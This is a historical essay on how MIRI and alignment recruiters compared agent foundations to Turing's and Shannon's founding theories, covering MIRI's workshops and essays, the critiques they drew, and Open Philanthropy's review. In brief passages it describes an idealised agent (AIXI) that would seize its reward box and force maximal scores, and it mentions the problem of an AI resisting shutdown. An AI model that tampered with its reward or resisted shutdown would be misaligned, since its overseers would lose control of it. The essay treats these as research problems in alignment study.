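# Shannon and Turing comparisons in recruiting and funding mathematicians for AI alignment

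## What Turing and Shannon did, and why recruiters cite them

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. One branch, agent foundations, seeks mathematical definitions of agency, reasoning, goals and decisions. Work under that name began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The field needs mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, most of whom already work on other problems.

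Since about 2013, people trying to recruit mathematicians to AI alignment have often cited Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. They argue that the word "agent" is about as vague today as "computation" was before Turing or "information" was before Shannon, and that a good theorist could do for agents what those two did for their subjects. A founding theory is a mathematical theory that gives a vague subject its basic definitions and limits, and the founding-theory comparison is the argument that alignment needs such a theory and can get one. The strength of that argument depends on what Turing and Shannon actually did and how long it took others to use their work.

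### Turing and the human computer

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated with pencil and paper. David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem* (decision problem), which was still open, was to find a general procedure that such a person could follow to determine whether a given formula of logic is provable. Mathematicians could show that a procedure existed by writing one down, but to show that none existed they first had to define "procedure".

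Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based his definition of a computable number on how a person calculates by hand. At any moment the person sees a limited number of symbols and is in one of a limited number of states of mind. Together these determine what the person does next, which may be to change a symbol, look at a nearby square of the paper, or enter another state of mind. Turing replaced the person with a machine that has a finite table of rules and a tape of squares, which it scans one at a time. His first example has four states and prints 010101 forever. A number is computable if some such machine can write out its digits. Turing conceded that any argument that this definition covers all of computation must ultimately appeal to intuition.

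Turing showed that the rule table of any of his machines can be written as a string of symbols. He then described one fixed machine that, given such a string on its tape, prints whatever the described machine would print. This universal machine is the idea of the general-purpose computer. Turing also proved that no machine can read an arbitrary description and tell whether the machine it describes will print digits forever or get stuck.

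If a tester could identify every machine that gets stuck, one could use it to build a machine H. H goes through the whole numbers in order, treats each as the code of a machine, and uses the tester to discard the ones that get stuck. For the *n*th machine that survives, H works out that machine's *n*th digit and prints it. Each of these steps comes to an end, so H never gets stuck. But H eventually reaches its own code number. The tester has to pass it, so H must work out the digit of its own output that it is about to print. It can only do that by repeating the same step endlessly, so it gets stuck. This contradiction shows that the tester can't exist, and from there Turing showed that the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution.

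Turing did all this before electronic computers existed. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), submitted in November 1949, discusses trying out a simple strategy on one of the computers "now being constructed". The machines therefore came about thirteen years after the definition. This is a loose measure, because it dates the hardware but doesn't show that the engineers needed the theorem to build it.

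### Kolmogorov, where practice came first

Andrei Kolmogorov published a short set of axioms for probability in 1933. They start with a set of possible outcomes, whose subsets are called events. Each event has a probability, which is a number no smaller than zero. The whole set has probability 1, and the probability of a union of non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities. The rest of probability theory consists of definitions and theorems built on these rules.

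Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, credit Kolmogorov's book with establishing the modern formalism and explaining how it connects to experience. They trace both contributions to earlier scholars whose ideas Kolmogorov synthesised.

Gamblers and insurers had been calculating with probabilities for more than two centuries when Kolmogorov made the subject rigorous in 1933, so there is no delay from theory to practice to measure. His work was a real achievement, but a different one from defining computation before electronic computers existed.

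### Shannon in 1948: a limit without a method

Shannon's case is somewhere between the two. When he worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, telegraphs, telephones and television were already in use, but engineers had no general account of how much information a noisy channel could carry.

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, began by setting meaning aside. He treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, any of which the equipment must be able to handle. He measured the uncertainty of a selection with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only formula that meets three reasonable requirements. He added that the theory didn't need this proof and that the real justification for the definitions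 was their implications.

In Shannon's own example, a source sends 1,000 bits a second through a channel that corrupts 1% of them. The true rate is 919 bits a second, which is the 1,000 sent minus 81 for the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent. Subtracting only the ten wrong bits would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. If half the bits arrived wrong, the same method would give 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin. Shannon's measure is now called mutual information, and some alignment theorists hold it up as a model of a good definition. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate, measured this way, that any source can achieve on it.

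Now take a worse channel, one that flips each bit independently with probability 0.11. For a channel of this type Shannon's formula reduces to

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With p = 0.11, the two terms of H are about 0.350 and 0.150, so H(0.11) ≈ 0.5 and the capacity is about 0.5 bit per use. Reliable transmission therefore requires sending about two bits for each bit of message.

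Two sent bits per message bit is hard to reach with repetition, the obvious defence against noise. If the sender sends every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, about 3.4% of the message bits still come out wrong. With five copies of each bit, the figure is 1.1%. Pushing it towards zero takes more and more repetition, so the transmission rate also falls towards zero. Shannon acknowledged that one would expect this of any scheme, but proved that at any rate below capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes with a fixed number of sent bits per message bit.

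A rough count explains the number. In a block of 1,000 bits, the channel flips about 110, and there are around 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose which ones. Each transmitted block can therefore arrive as any one of a set of about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, enough for about 2⁵⁰⁰ sets that don't overlap, so a block can carry about 500 bits of message.

That argument gives the upper limit. Shannon chose the codewords at random to show that codes can approach this limit, and *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) explains the argument simply for the bit-flipping channel. At rates a little below capacity, the chance that a wrong codeword lies close enough to the received string to cause confusion shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. The average error over all random codes is then small, so at least one code must have an error that small.

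Errors are unavoidable above capacity, and mathematicians are still refining the bounds on how many there must be. *Entropy of Bernoulli Measures Conditioned on Affine Subspaces* (2026) contains a lower bound for linear codes, in which adding two codewords bit by bit, without carrying, gives another codeword. At a rate R above capacity C, the share of wrong message bits is at least (p/H(p)) × (R − C). For the 11% channel, that is 0.22 × (R − 0.5). Sending three message bits in every four transmitted bits makes R 0.75, so at least 5.5% of the message bits will be wrong. With no coding, R is 1 and the bound is 11%, which equals the channel's raw error rate.

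Shannon didn't supply a code that anyone could use near the limit. A random code has no structure to exploit, so the straightforward decoder compares what it received with every codeword, and a code for 500-bit messages has 2⁵⁰⁰ of them. Shannon called his proof's method "generally impractical" for constructing codes, and he knew of no explicit near-ideal codes outside trivial and limiting cases.

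### Forty-five years to a practical code

Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, describe the long search for codes that approach capacity. For the first couple of decades, most coding theorists used algebra to make codewords differ from one another in as many places as possible. This produced many useful codes but was the wrong way to reach capacity, even on the bit-flipping channel. By 1962 Robert Gallager had invented low-density parity-check codes, which belong to the family that eventually succeeded. They were too complex for the hardware of the time, and coding theorists largely forgot them for more than thirty years. Costello and Forney find the later part of that neglect hard to explain.

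The breakthrough came in 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. Many in the field assumed they had made an arithmetic error, but other laboratories confirmed the results within a year. On the standard model of a channel with random electrical noise, a turbo code came within about 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, so it needed roughly 17% more signal energy than the theoretical minimum. Revived and improved versions of Gallager's codes later came within 0.04 decibels in simulation. For binary symmetric channels like the one in the example, *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015) credits another family, polar codes, with provably reaching the limit at low complexity.

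So practical codes near the limit arrived about 45 years after 1948. Engineers had plenty of codes to use in the meantime. Shannon's article includes an error-correcting code by his colleague Richard Hamming, and an international modem standard of 1986 relied on coding. The theorem also let engineers calculate at any point how many decibels they could still gain, which was arguably the most useful thing the founding theory did for them during those decades.

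### Shannon in 1950: a method nobody could run

Pitches often conflate Shannon's 1950 chess article with his 1948 theory, although the two make nearly opposite points. In 1948 he proved that good codes exist but gave no usable way to find them, whereas the chess article described an explicit procedure for perfect play and showed that no machine could carry it out.

Game theory already implied that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. To find out which, Shannon explained, list every legal move, every reply to it and so on to the end of each possible game, then work backwards from the results. The rules force every game to finish, so the list is finite. It is also absurdly long. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon reckoned that a machine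 checking one per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. (His own figures in fact give more than 10¹⁰⁶.)

This is a solution in principle, or unbounded solution, meaning a procedure that would solve the problem given unlimited computing power. Shannon spent most of the article on a practical substitute. His program would look only a few moves ahead, score the positions there by a rough formula (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, with adjustments for things like mobility), and choose the move that leaves the opponent's best reply least damaging. It follows the same procedure as the perfect program but stops the search early and uses an estimate from there. IBM's Deep Blue, which also combined search with evaluation, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after the article was published, though perfect play from the opening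 position was still not possible.

### Three claims for a recruiter

Recruiters can use these works to argue that such theories can be built early, that a solution in principle should come before a practical one, and that a few people can do the work. MIRI based much of its early appeal on this history.

The claim that these mathematicians worked early rests mostly on Turing. Kolmogorov came late to a busy subject, and Shannon's 1948 article opens with new kinds of modulation that were already in development. Even Turing could look at how people computed by hand, as they had for centuries, and ask what they did at each step. One can fairly ask whether a theorist of very capable AI systems has anything comparable to observe.

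Chess most clearly supports finding a solution in principle first, because its practical method visibly grew out of the ideal one. Coding supports this less clearly. Random-like codes did eventually succeed, as the 1948 proof hinted, but Berrou was a professor of circuit design who came to turbo codes through a plan to put a decoder on a chip. In both fields, over forty years passed between the theory and the achievement people now remember. That delay put nobody in danger in chess, but if alignment has to be solved before a particular system is built, a theory that takes 45 years to produce results may be of little use unless it helps sooner, as Shannon's did by giving engineers a benchmark.

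Few people were involved, but Turing and Shannon were not alone. Alonzo Church had independently published a definition of computability equivalent to Turing's and a similar conclusion about the Entscheidungsproblem. Shannon named Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley as the basis for his theory, and noted that Robert Fano had found substantially the same method for encoding messages on a noiseless channel. When two people reach the same result separately, the problem was probably ready to be solved, and a recruiter would need to argue that alignment is ready too. These examples can't settle that, because recruitment talks leave out failed attempts to found theories. They show that a few people can sometimes succeed, but not how likely success is.

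## MIRI's essays and workshops, 2013 to 2016

MIRI's first model was Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studied how to infer causes from data, rather than Turing or Shannon. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, used Pearl's work as his example in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). In his account, philosophers wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought that only experiments could show it. In the 1990s Pearl and others proved that data alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that makes the inference in seconds.

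Suppose that rain and a garden sprinkler occur independently, and that each wets the lawn. Records for a whole year show no connection between them. Among the days when the lawn was wet, however, the two are connected, because if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. A common cause produces the opposite pattern, in which its two effects are connected overall but become independent once the cause is held fixed. Given some assumptions, we can therefore tell from the pattern of dependence that the wet lawn is the effect.

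Muehlhauser placed the problems of "Friendly AI", MIRI's name at the time for what became alignment, along the same line from philosophy to engineering. A few parts of these problems had already moved from philosophy towards mathematics. Douglas Hofstadter had suggested that two players who reason identically should cooperate, since each can expect the other to make the same choice, and Muehlhauser reported that people at MIRI's workshops had turned most of that idea into mathematics. But he warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out than at turning mathematics into engineering. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that some sophisticated thinkers had called a perfect theory of induction, but that he thought didn't fully solve the problem.

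Even Pearl's case fits the three stages imperfectly. A commenter on the copy of Muehlhauser's essay on LessWrong, a forum that many of MIRI's supporters read, pointed out that the biologist Sewall Wright had solved the problem for linear relationships. Wright did so in the 1920s for his own work on heredity, so a practising scientist supplied some of the mathematics long before Pearl. The last stage also didn't appeal to every mathematician. One differential geometer said that the word "engineering" in a forum's title would put him off.

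### Shannon enters through chess

The comparison to Shannon appeared in MIRI's writing at the end of 2014. On 23 December, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI announced a paper that set out six research topics for mathematicians and computer scientists. In that paper, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone can't justify confidence in a system smarter than people, and that someone must also understand why it should behave well. They divided this understanding into knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and knowing why a particular practical system solves it. They said the second part has to wait until such systems exist, but the first is a theoretical problem that researchers can start on now.

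Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a touring automaton that appeared to play chess. Poe argued that a mere machine could not play, because each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while in chess neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply follows necessarily from the position. The Turk was a hoax, as Poe concluded, but machines can play chess. Soares and Fallenstein answered his argument with Shannon's 1950 article, which described searching a tree of possible moves backwards from the results. They wanted foundations for general intelligence "in the same sense" that Shannon had provided them for computer chess.

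MIRI's agenda draws on Shannon's chess article, and information theory plays no part in the argument. Soares and Fallenstein also conceded that application has often preceded theory, but argued that theory must come first when mistakes can kill people. That is a claim about what safety requires, and historical examples, however many, don't make it evidence that the theory will be available in time.

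MIRI later retitled the paper *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and offered it, with six supporting papers, as a guide for researchers who wanted to begin early work on alignment. The comparison appears more clearly in this paper than in any other text meant for recruits.

### The Jupiter-sized computer

Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, made the full argument in July 2015 in *MIRI's Approach*, a post for its summer fundraiser (Soares, 2015). He explained that MIRI chose its problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. It then kept the problems that mathematicians could already make progress on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI system.

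Soares began with the example of two researchers, Bird and Layzell, who had used a search program modelled on evolution to design a circuit that oscillates. One of the program's designs ignored the capacitor, an essential part of any oscillator a person would build, and used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception. Soares inferred that a far more capable search process would find stranger solutions, and that its designers would need to understand it as well as test it.

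Soares then asked what program you would write if you had a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories, and your only goal was to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. He answered that nobody knew, and that the missing piece couldn't be computing power, because the thought experiment already includes as much as anyone could want.

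The nearest thing to an answer was AIXI, a design that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings. It discards the programs that contradict what it has observed and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. Say it has observed the digits 010101. "Alternate forever" fits, and so does "alternate a thousand times, then print zeros". If the second program takes ten more bits to write, it gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected reward, where the reward is a number it receives from outside. No physical computer could run AIXI, but in principle it solves the problem of earning rewards in an unknown environment.

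AIXI doesn't solve the diamond problem. It uses its hypotheses only to predict what it will observe, and never looks inside them. That is enough if the goal is a high score from an indestructible box. If the box can break, the best plan is probably to open it and make it print the highest score forever. To make diamond, a program would have to look inside a hypothesis, find the carbon atoms and count the bonds. It would also have to still recognize carbon atoms after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares said that nobody could write that program even by brute force. AIXI also stands outside the world it models, whereas a real machine has to reason about an environment that contains it.

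From this he drew his main distinction, between problems where researchers know a solution in principle and need a practical one, and problems where they don't know a solution even in principle. He put computer vision in the first group and said that deep learning is a powerful tool for such problems. He wanted MIRI to work on the second group.

Soares ended the essay with the history, repeating the story of Poe and Shannon, including the long wait for Deep Blue. He added that the founders of DeepMind had named Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, which built on Hutter's theory, as one of four signs that the time had come to work on general AI. He claimed that people predict technology badly but have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades in advance when they put in the effort. His examples were Turing and Alonzo Church for computation, Kolmogorov for uncertainty, and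 Shannon and his contemporaries for chess.

Soares thought probability was a particularly good analogy. Philosophers and mathematicians had repeatedly run into paradoxes about chance until Kolmogorov and others gave the subject formal foundations, and designers of all kinds of AI systems now use the results. This is a fair argument that foundations are useful, but it doesn't support the claim about timing, because Kolmogorov's axioms came decades before their application only if the application is AI.

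### What MIRI offered at its workshops

MIRI's workshop invitations were quite different from these texts. MIRI (2013) announced a workshop in Oxford for that November and listed its topics as reflective agents, probabilistic logic, and the assignment of prior probabilities to logical statements. The notice for the December 2013 workshop listed "the Löbian obstacle" and the intersection of logic and probability. MIRI's *Research Workshops*, which covers 2013 to 2018, lists names, affiliations, topics and results, and mentions Turing only in the name of one participant's employer, Turing Inc.

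The December workshop has the best public record. John Baez, a mathematical physicist with a widely read blog, attended and wrote about it. *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014), a blog post about his report, gives the workshop's two themes as scientific induction in mathematics and Löb's theorem, both problems a logician could recognise without caring about AI. MIRI recommended Baez's post as an introduction to the seven short write-ups it published in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*.

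Scientific induction in mathematics means gaining confidence in a statement before anyone has proved it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Each even number that passes the check seems to add a little evidence, but ordinary probability theory can't represent this, because it requires probability 1 for anything that follows logically from what one already accepts, however hard the proof is to find. In July 2013, workshop participants proved that a natural fix can fail. A method that learns to give high probability to every true statement of Goldbach's form, where one can check each number separately, can end up giving probability zero to true statements of a slightly more complicated form. The twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by two, has this more complicated form.

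The Löbian obstacle concerns an AI system that rewrites itself. Such a program might act only when it can prove from certain axioms that the action is safe. To approve a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, without checking each of its future proofs, the program would have to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out for any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, because such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The program could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each later successor would need weaker axioms than the one before.

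In April 2013, participants also improved on earlier work by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, using Löb's theorem to show how programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are two copies of a program that can read the other's code and cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. The statement "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate" is therefore itself provable, and by Löb's theorem, so is "both cooperate". The programs find this proof and cooperate. Muehlhauser was referring to this result when he said that Hofstadter's idea had become mathematics.

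MIRI made one claim in this period that does sound like a founding theory. MIRI (2013), a March report on the first workshop, described what seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system that reasons about itself. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent formal language can't define its own truth, since it could then state the liar paradox. The workshop participants got round this by letting the system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, with a little slack in how precisely it knows them. MIRI hoped the same approach would also get round Löb's theorem, but nobody had tried it yet.

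MIRI put even less weight on precedent in its summer fellows programme, which it ran every year from 2015 with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) presented that year's two-week course as a way for new researchers to start contributing to MIRI's technical agenda. By 2018 the course lasted 18 days, and the first skills listed in *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* were applied rationality and clear thinking about the foundations of AI. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* described the fifth programme, in 2019, as an "extended retreat for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers". The courses offered training and time to work on open questions.

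Volunteers also ran local workshops under the name MIRIx. Eisenstat (2015), in *MIRIxUW workshop report*, described a day when four people read papers about reasoning under logical uncertainty. He treated Shannon's information theory as a tool, listing it with computability theory and semidefinite programming among the fields involved, but thought first-order logic was the most important for a newcomer to learn.

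Andrew Critch of MIRI also led with a problem when he addressed professional logicians in November 2016. He opened his abstract for the University of Pennsylvania's *Logic and Computation Seminar* (2016) by asking whether there is a principled way to assign probabilities to conjectures before anyone proves or disproves them. He then described an algorithm for doing this, now known as logical induction, and gave its properties. For example, it comes to trust its own predictions and assigns high probability to provable statements long before anyone could find the proofs.

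It is fairly clear that MIRI used the comparison with Shannon's and Turing's founding theories to explain its research programme to donors and readers of its agenda, but invited mathematicians to work on particular problems. The announcements don't record private conversations, however, and some attendees had surely read the essays.

### Who came

The first workshop, in November 2012, had four participants, and MIRI added eight for the second, in April 2013. The table shows how many people were listed for later workshops.

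| Workshop | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 8 | Löbian obstacle, priors over logical statements |
| September 2013 | 11 | Decision theory |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | Reflective agents, probabilistic logic |
| December 2013 | 13 | Löbian obstacle, logic and probability |
| May 2014 | 9 | Various, for veterans only |
| May to August 2015 (six introductory workshops) | 9 at the first, 11 at each of the others | Decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about smarter agents |
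| April 2016 | 8 | Self-reference in type theory |
| May to June 2016 (four colloquium workshops) | 14 to 20 each | Transparency, robustness, preferences, multi-agent problems |
| August to December 2016 (three workshops) | 8 to 11 each | Machine learning and safety |
| November 2016 | 13 | Agent foundations, mostly for veterans |

MIRI recorded participants' affiliations but not their disciplines, so the exact number of mathematicians is unclear. Of the thirteen participants at the December 2013 workshop, nine listed a university, including Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and MIT, and two came from Google. The four workshops from July to December 2013 had 33 different participants, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder.

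The 2015 workshops were the broadest attempt to find newcomers. The same four MIRI researchers went to all six and met forty outsiders, none of whom came twice that summer. About two thirds of the forty were at universities or research institutes, and most of the rest worked in the technology industry or independently. Only five had been to one of the 2013 workshops.

Later entries in the list show that some participants joined MIRI. Benya Fallenstein came from Bristol, Soares from Google and LaVictoire from Quixey, and by May 2015 MIRI was listing all three as its own. Critch and Abram Demski, who were both at the July 2013 workshop, appear later as staff, as does Scott Garrabrant, who came from UCLA to the first workshop of 2015. The criterion that the new algorithm satisfies is named after Garrabrant in Critch's abstract. The workshops therefore worked as a way of hiring on a small scale.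 They also led to a result, since logical induction is an answer to the question about confidence in unproved statements that participants had discussed in 2013.

Baez didn't become a regular, and neither did most of the established academics. In July 2015, after two and a half years of workshops, Soares wrote that MIRI's research team had three people. The next year MIRI widened its appeal. With Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, it ran a three-week colloquium on robust and beneficial AI, with themes taken from the Future of Life Institute's list of research priorities. Researchers from Google and IBM attended. Between August and December, MIRI also held three workshops for people with a background in machine learning. It was now recruiting for work on existing systems as well as the foundational work its essays described.

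### Objections from history

Readers challenged the chess story as soon as the agenda came out. In the LessWrong discussion titled *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one commenter doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI, and expected the two to develop together. Another objected to the chess comparison and suggested bridges and aircraft instead. Engineers knew the basic laws of mechanics long before they could build very long bridges or flying machines. Materials and moving air behaved in ways too complicated to work out from those laws, so engineers had to experiment and theorise at the same time.

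Soares replied that nobody should try to build the Golden Gate Bridge or a 747 without the relevant physics. He agreed that theory isn't enough and that experiments are needed both before it, to find the right questions, and after it. But he thought the AI systems of 2014 were so far from general intelligence that experiments on them were unlikely to be relevant. In this reply he defends theory well enough but gives up most of the claim that it can come early. If experiments are needed to find the right questions, and the available systems are the wrong ones to experiment on, a theorist may well be working on the wrong questions. His reply also relied on an assumption about how AI would develop. Experiments in the following decade used neural networks, which were already the field's most active area in 2014.

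The chess story also simplifies the history by going straight from Poe to Shannon. It leaves out the mathematicians who had already worked out that chess has a solution in principle, and a machine that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in the 1910s, which Shannon mentioned in his own article. The machine followed explicit rules to win with king and rook against a lone king, so a very limited kind of practical machine chess existed before Shannon and without a search tree.

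More seriously, Soares wrote that many people who tried to establish foundations for a new field had succeeded, but he didn't say how many had tried and failed. One well-known attempt that fell short was Norbert Wiener's. His *Cybernetics* (1948) proposed a common science of control and communication in animals and machines. It inspired a great deal of work on feedback, but the unified science never took hold, and control engineering, computing and biology absorbed its useful parts.

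Catastrophe theory is the more instructive failure, because its mathematics was sound. René Thom studied systems that change smoothly until they suddenly jump, and he and others proved that when up to four factors control such a system, the jumps take only seven basic forms. Christopher Zeeman and others then applied the theory to aggression in dogs, stock market crashes and prison riots. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* that these applications rested on weak assumptions and explained little. A theorist of agents could likewise produce correct proofs about objects that turn out not to resemble AI systems.

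In "The Bandwagon", a one-page editorial of 1956, Shannon complained that information theory had become far more fashionable than its achievements justified. People in psychology, economics and other fields were borrowing its vocabulary, and he told them that a real application takes slow work with hypotheses and experiments. He had been able to skip much of that work because telephone engineers had already found out what mattered about a channel. His warning was about stretching a finished theory, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants to build a new one. But it is a reason not to treat his success as a recipe that others can follow in any vague subject.

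A defender of MIRI can answer that the success rate need not be high. If a workable theory of agents would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and only a few people are needed to look for it, then a one-in-twenty chance of finding it may be worth funding. That seems right to me, but the argument relies on the stakes rather than the track record. It also adds little support for the claim that a few people are enough.

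### Does the ideal solution have to come first?

The remaining claim is that researchers should find a solution in principle before a practical one. Mark Friedenbach, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, disputed its premise. A practical chess program approximates perfect play, but he saw no evidence that intelligence approximates anything. He argued that human intelligence, the only general intelligence anyone has seen, is a large collection of learned shortcuts that evolution put together, and he compared the search for an ideal version to the search for El Dorado. Soares answered that anyone who could build such a collection on a real computer should also be able to say how to do it on an unlimited one, which is strictly easier. He added that he had never seen a version for an unlimited computer that would work reliably.

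That reply is correct. Any practical method also runs on an unlimited computer, so a practical solution is also a solution in principle. But it doesn't follow that anyone will find the ideal version first, or will understand the practical one.

Another reader, Jacob Cannell, argued the same point in the comments on *MIRI's Approach*. He compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers combine approximations and test them because the trade-offs are too complicated to analyse formally. He also suspected that assuming unlimited computing power makes the problem harder to think about. In his view, a machine that can predict the distant future in full detail needs a goal that makes sense for all of it, whereas a child starts with a small model of the world and simple wants, and both grow together. Another commenter argued that the puzzle about carbon atoms arises only for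 a machine with one true model of the world, and that real systems switch between rough and detailed models as needed.

Soares replied with the example of 1970s expert systems, programs that reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. He said their builders could have argued that the world is messy and that only complicated rules of thumb would work. They would have been wrong, he said, because Pearl and others then connected networks of probabilities to Bayesian inference, and better methods replaced a whole class of improvised ones. Cannell remembered the history differently. By his account, Pearl's methods replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and hand-written rules dominated the rest for decades, until neural networks began to displace them.

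In the same exchange, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a machine build models of the world at many levels. He strongly expected the programmer to explain an algorithm. He allowed that Cannell might instead expect to hear that nobody knows how the machine does it, because it is just a big neural network that someone trained for a long time. The second answer has turned out much closer to the truth. Developers trained neural networks into capable general-purpose systems without first learning how to solve Soares's diamond problem.

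So his claim is wrong about what people need to build powerful AI. He had partly allowed for this, telling Friedenbach that piling up heuristics might succeed and would then be much more likely to produce a dangerous system. But asking what one couldn't do even with unlimited computing power is still a good way to discover what one doesn't understand, and it needs no advanced machine to experiment on. Asking this about AIXI, which looked like a complete answer, showed that it has no way to pursue anything except its reward. Of the three claims a recruiter might make from the history, this narrower one holds up best. It is close to what MIRI later called deconfusion, which means making a topic clear enough to discuss without talking nonsense. A recruiter who relies on it can promise a better grasp of the problem, which is much less than Turing and Shannon delivered.

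Even this assumes that a theory can make agency clear. In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called this assumption "realism about rationality". The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* records the phrase and the later dispute over its meaning. Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple formula that gives an organism's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks that intelligence is like momentum. Ngo thought it was probably more like fitness, since the intelligence of people, animals and neural networks all looks messy. He gave this as a reason for his doubts about agent foundations and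 didn't claim to have proved it.

His example still leaves room for mathematics. Biologists can't calculate fitness from scratch, but population geneticists take it as a given number and work out what follows. In a simple organism with one copy of each gene, the ratio of a variant with a 1% advantage to its rival grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so the variant goes from one in a thousand to half the population in about 700 generations. Sewall Wright, the biologist who anticipated part of Pearl's work, helped to found this theory. A theory of agents could similarly start from an agent's goals or beliefs without explaining how they arise in a particular neural network. Such a theory would be useful, but people would still need other methods to find out a given system's goals.

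Demski, who had joined MIRI's staff by then, replied that he didn't recognise himself in the description. He objected mainly to the word "realism" and called the position a straw man. Even if he became strongly anti-realist about rationality, he said, it would hardly change how important he thought MIRI's kind of research was. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about the things people describe with words like "agency", and he thought AI safety work had poor prospects while that confusion lasted. This case for the research doesn't depend on finding anything as clean as Shannon's formula, but a recruiter who relies on it can no longer present such a result as the likely reward.

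Ngo later wrote that he had come to endorse something very close to the view he had criticised, and that researchers should treat even ethics and sociology much more like physics.

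## Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI

Ngo and Demski disagreed about what a theory of agents could achieve, and donors had to decide whether to fund work on one. Staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures jointly ran Open Philanthropy, the donor that examined the question most closely. MIRI (2016) lists public exchanges with these staff going back to May 2012, four years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

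### The 2013 conversation

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, called a meeting with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky because he thought parts of MIRI's strategy were bad. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript.

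Muehlhauser said that technical problems attract exceptionally clever people more easily than strategic questions do, so the mathematics was partly a way to reach mathematicians. He wanted them to think about strategy too once they arrived, and he was recruiting workshop participants for a reading group on the draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Several workshops covered the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky didn't consider it a big obstacle to AI and thought the eventual theory might never run into it. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy" and other people could work on it. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had still assumed that MIRI thought the problem had to be solved. A mathematician who came to a workshop could easily have made the same mistake.

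Steinhardt was more interested in how an AI system with unlimited computing power could learn what somebody wants. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the system learns a species' values from its brains without acquiring a reason to rewrite those brains. He also described a machine that pursues a goal but has no reason to keep people from shutting it down with a button. Yudkowsky admitted that these problems were less clearly defined, though they were closer to the danger MIRI worried about. He thought he had to do most of the work on a problem before anyone else could take it over.

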